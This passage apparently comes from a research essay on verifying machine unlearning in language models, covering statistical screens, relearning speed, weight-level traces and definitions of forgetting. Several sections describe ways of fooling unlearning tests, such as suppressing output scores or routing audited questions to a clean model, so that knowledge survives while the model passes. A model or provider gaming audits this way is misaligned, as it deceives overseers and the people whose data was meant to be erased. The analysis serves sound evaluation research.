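Passing the screen is weaker evidence than failing it. Of the 322 altered models that passed, only 28 percent were close enough to the never-learned level to count as equivalent to it. Yang and Yeung set the tolerance for equivalence by retraining reference models from scratch and measuring how much they disagreed. In the median model family, 90 percent of the differences on individual facts were below 0.93 nats, but in the Qwen family the corresponding threshold was 2.92 nats. A difference below the family's threshold between an unlearned model and a single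 reference could be noise.

Tying the tolerance to this noise makes the tests easier to pass for models whose training is less repeatable. Only 38 models passed the final set of tests, which compared each model with the reference, and 29 of those were Qwen models. When Yang and Yeung applied the strictest family's tolerance to every model, the number that passed fell to 4.

Comparison with the reference model also showed that Yang and Yeung's initial fixed thresholds were stricter than the training could satisfy. One of them set a minimum probability for the facts a model was supposed to keep. Only 3 of the 820 altered models met all the thresholds, but the reference model met them in only 1 of 45 cases, and even the model that had learned all eight facts usually failed the threshold for facts to keep. The altered models' low pass rate therefore doesn't by itself show that unlearning failed.

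Yang and Yeung then tried to fool their tests. They subtracted 10 from the output scores of the forgotten answers' tokens in the model that knew everything, which left its knowledge intact. This lowers a token's probability from one half to about 1 in 22,000, which may be close to what a model that had never seen the invented name would give it. The screen alone accepted these models in 28 of 45 cases, because it only checks for facts that are too familiar. The full set of output tests still accepted them in 12. Brief retraining or access to the weights should reveal that the knowledge is still there, but the tests used neither.

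### How many comparison facts a test needs

An earlier version of the screen could not have rejected any model, for a reason that had nothing to do with the models. It used only four never-seen facts to compare with the four forgotten ones. If nothing remains of the forgotten facts, they are equally likely to take any four of the eight places in the ranking, and there are

$$\binom{8}{4} = 70$$

ways to choose those places. The strongest possible sign of memory is all four at the bottom, which happens by chance one time in 70, a p-value of 0.014. For a single model, that would pass the usual 5 percent level.

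But most of the combinations had 20 altered models to test, and 20 tests at the 5 percent level would often produce a false alarm. The correction that Yang and Yeung used requires the most extreme result to reach 0.05/20, or 1 in 400. With only 70 orderings, that can't happen however well a model remembers, so the screen rejected none of the 820 models. With sixteen comparison facts there are

$$\binom{20}{4} = 4{,}845$$

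orderings, and the same test rejected 498.

In general, with $m$ forgotten facts, $n$ comparison facts, $K$ models and a significance level of $\alpha$, a rejection is possible only if

$$\binom{m+n}{m} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha}.$$

Eight comparison facts would have been enough here, since they give 495 orderings. They are also easy to add because nobody trains on them, whereas adding forgotten facts changes the experiment. Meeting the bound only makes a rejection possible, though, and a test with four forgotten facts can still miss a faint trace.

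### Equal outputs, unequal weights

A model may still store a fact even if its outputs match those of a model that never learned it, on a broad range of text. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs almost agreed on text in both languages. When they retrained both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A network with random starting weights, trained to imitate the same English-only model, learned Korean at about the English-only model's pace, so the bilingual model's advantage must have come from something its old weights still held. Lee and colleagues got the same result when the skills to forget were multiplication and division.

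A model that never learned the fact thus gives relearning tests a baseline speed, which many of them lack. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a model whose original training had left out the relevant tokens needed 13 times as much retraining data to learn a subject as a model treated with RMU needed to regain it. This difference is good evidence that a trace of the subject survived RMU.

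Slow relearning doesn't prove that a model is in the never-learned state. *DETER* (2026) reports that filtering a subject out of the original training and also actively suppressing it makes a model harder to teach than filtering alone, so a model can relearn more slowly than one that merely never saw the material. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) recommends comparing hidden states before and after unlearning, because a provider can make a model's outputs look right without removing anything.

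### Why no list of questions can certify erasure

Yang and Yeung's trick with the output scores is one example of a general problem, for which they sketch an argument. Suppose a test consists of a finite list of questions $Q$ and looks only at a model's answers. Let $E$ be a model without the fact and $H$ a model that holds it. Now build a third model:

$$C(q) = \begin{cases} E(q) & \text{if } q \text{ is in } Q,\\ H(q) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

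$C$ answers every question on the list exactly as $E$ does, so both must get the same result on the test. If $E$ passes, as it should, $C$ also passes, even though it will state the fact when asked in any other way.

Yang and Yeung built something similar, a router that sends any question naming a forgotten subject to the starting model and every other question to the model that knows the facts. Their screen rejected the router in 35 of 45 cases and passed it in the other 10. It could reject the router because the answers about forgotten and never-seen facts came from two different models, whose scores did not quite match.

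The argument depends on three assumptions, and relaxing any of them opens a way out:

- The test sees only outputs. Someone who can read the weights might find the router.
- The questions are fixed before anyone builds $C$. If a tester draws them at random afterwards, $C$ cannot be ready for them. If 300 random questions all fail to bring out the fact, the tester can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of such questions would. That limits how often the fact comes out, but doesn't show that it is gone.
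- Any model at all might be the one under test. Gradient ascent is unlikely to produce a router by accident, which is why Yang and Yeung claim only that their tests work on models from ordinary unlearning methods, not on models built to deceive.

In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed that training with or without a given example can produce the same weights. Each training step averages over a small batch, so one can swap in other examples that produce almost the same step. Thudi and colleagues conclude that weights alone can't prove that a developer left some data out, and that only an audit of the training procedure could. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) replies that such substitutes almost never turn up by chance, so someone has to engineer them.

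That reply matters a lot for the question of storage, because whoever engineers the substitutes picks them to reproduce the effect of the original data. If the original data had been different, the substitutes would have been too, so information about the data still gets into the weights. Thudi and colleagues' result is therefore a serious problem for proving which data a developer used, but less of a problem for defining what the weights hold.

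### A lost key

All of these tests rely on some means of retrieval, such as a question, a decoder or a round of retraining. Deeb and Roger's definition of removal involves no retrieval and requires only that the weights after unlearning do not depend on the answer. Three hypothetical cases show where this definition matches ordinary ideas of memory and where it doesn't.

Suppose a model's weights hold someone's birth year in encrypted form, and the only copy of the key is gone. Whether the year is still stored depends on the kind of key. Suppose the encryption added a secret random digit to the last digit of the year and dropped any carry. If the stored digit is 3, each of the ten possible original digits had the same chance of producing it. This is a storage failure, because the weights hold no information about the original digit and even unlimited computing power could not recover it from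 them. Finding the key would bring the year back, but only because the key supplies information that the weights lack.

Now suppose that a single 128-bit key encrypts a thousand pages of biography. Almost certainly only one key produces readable text, so someone with unlimited time could find it by trying all $2^{128}$. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes this point with intercepted messages, which can contain a great deal of information about an enemy's plans in the mathematical sense and still be useless to whoever intercepts them. By Deeb and Roger's definition, the biography is still in the weights, but for any practical purpose it is as lost as the digit.

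### A fact that follows from other facts

Suppose a developer deletes the record of Ana's birthday, but the model retains Ben's birthday and the fact that he is her twin, so it can still infer hers. A model trained on everything except Ana's record could do the same, so Yoon and colleagues would count the record as successfully unlearned. It would not count as unlearned under Deeb and Roger's definition, because if Ana had been born on another day, Ben's record would have been different and so would the weights.

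"Never learned the fact" is therefore ambiguous. The reference model's training data could lack only the record itself, or it could also lack everything that implies the record. A publisher who wants a book removed from the training data needs the first kind of reference, while Ana, who wants her birthday kept private, needs the second. Editing Ben's birthday could show whether the model stores Ana's birthday or infers it. If the answer about Ana changes too, the model was inferring it from Ben's.

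Yang and Yeung found a milder version of this problem in TOFU. The TOFU reference model was never trained on the forgotten authors, but its surprisal on the answers about them was only 0.5 to 2 nats because those answers follow a predictable style. Its surprisal on completely new questions would be a poor guide to that level, since matched never-seen questions scored about 8 nats in their comparison. Their screen uses never-seen facts as its baseline, and it rejected all 16 altered models in each of three runs. Never-seen facts can stand in for a never-trained model when the facts are arbitrary, but not when a model can infer them. Under some further assumptions, Yang and Yeung prove that no selection rule without access to the reference can be reliable if it cannot distinguish these two situations.

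### A decoder as large as the model

In the last case, the fact can be recovered only by a decoder with as many weights as the model itself. It seems wrong to say that the model remembers a fact if another model has to do most of the computation needed to recover it. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) describes a measure that depends on which decoders are allowed. For a given family of decoders, let $s_0$ be the lowest average surprise at the answer that any of them can reach without seeing the hidden state, and let $s_h$ be the lowest they can reach when they see it. The *usable information* in the hidden state is the difference, $s_0 - s_h$. Encrypting the hidden state can reduce this to almost zero for realistic decoders. If the family contains every possible function, usable information becomes ordinary mutual information, and encryption makes no difference.

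Suppose an invented author is equally likely to come from any of four cities. Without the hidden state, the surprise about the author's city is 2 bits. A linear decoder given the hidden state might not reduce that surprise, in which case it finds no usable information. A much larger decoder might reduce it to 0.5 bits on the unlearned model, which looks like 1.5 bits of memory. But if the same kind of decoder, trained the same way on a reference model that never learned the fact, reduces the surprise to 1.6 bits, then 0.4 of those 1.5 bits come from the question or the decoder, and only 1.1 come from what the unlearned model had learned.

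The decoder's size does not matter for this subtraction if the decoder is tested on facts it was not trained on and could not infer. The answer then can't have come from the decoder, so the model stored the fact. Needing a large decoder shows that the fact is hard to access.

### Strict and relative definitions

In *Forgetting*, Michael Davis counts a memory as totally erased only if every cellular and molecular change that formed it has returned to its original state, because any residue might allow some recall or faster relearning. Nobody can currently check this, even in a very simple animal, and Davis thinks the idea of total erasure is not scientifically useful because probably nobody will ever prove a case of it.

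That standard is stricter than necessary. The ROME edit in the 2×2 example left a lasting change in the matrix, but that change contained no information about the old value. Deeb and Roger's definition allows such a change while still ruling out recovery by any possible technique.

Other definitions refer to particular cues or methods. John Wixted, in another part of *Forgetting*, counts an item $i$ as forgotten if the same cue $q$ is less likely to bring it back at a later time $t_2$ than at an earlier time $t_1$:

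$$p(R_{i,t_1} \mid q) > p(R_{i,t_2} \mid q).$$

This is easy to test, but it covers both storage and access failures. Lizzo and Heck define information as inaccessible if no method in a specified family can recover it. The family could be every prompt up to a certain length, or it could include retraining and access to the weights. Dingeto's definition of erasure is of this type, and its family includes any method that leaves the weights unchanged.

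The best argument for a strict definition is that it describes the model rather than the people investigating it. On a relative definition, a fact can become forgotten because someone loses a key, and stop being forgotten because someone invents a better prompt, even though the weights have not changed. David Rubin accepts this consequence for people, saying in effect that if a building burns down, the memories that only a visit would have revived are now forgotten. That is a reasonable way to talk about someone's life, but it would be a strange way to describe what anisomycin did to a mouse's brain. A strict definition also makes sense of mistakes. When a new method recovers a fact that every earlier test had missed, the natural conclusion is that the earlier verdict was already wrong when it was made. Ana has a similar reason to prefer a strict definition, since she needs protection from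 methods that nobody has invented yet.

The best argument for a relative definition is that the strict definition treats very different cases alike. It counts the biography behind the lost key as stored, just like one that the model recites on request. It also counts any trace of a fact as storage, however faint. If unlearning left a trace that raised the odds of the right birthday by one part in a million, the birthday would still count as stored, although no one could learn anything from that trace. Yoon and colleagues allow a tolerance in their definition of approximate unlearning because exact unlearning is rarely attainable for large models. Researchers can also test a relative claim. "No prompt under 100 tokens and no retraining on unrelated facts recovers this" has a clear meaning, even though later work could show it to be false.

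The two kinds of definition are compatible if recovery always means doing better than the never-learned reference under the same methods. Adding methods to the list can then make a forgotten fact recoverable, but not the reverse. The strict definition is the case where the list contains every possible method. Algebra proves that no method would work for the 2×2 matrix, but for a large model, experiments can only provide evidence for or against this.
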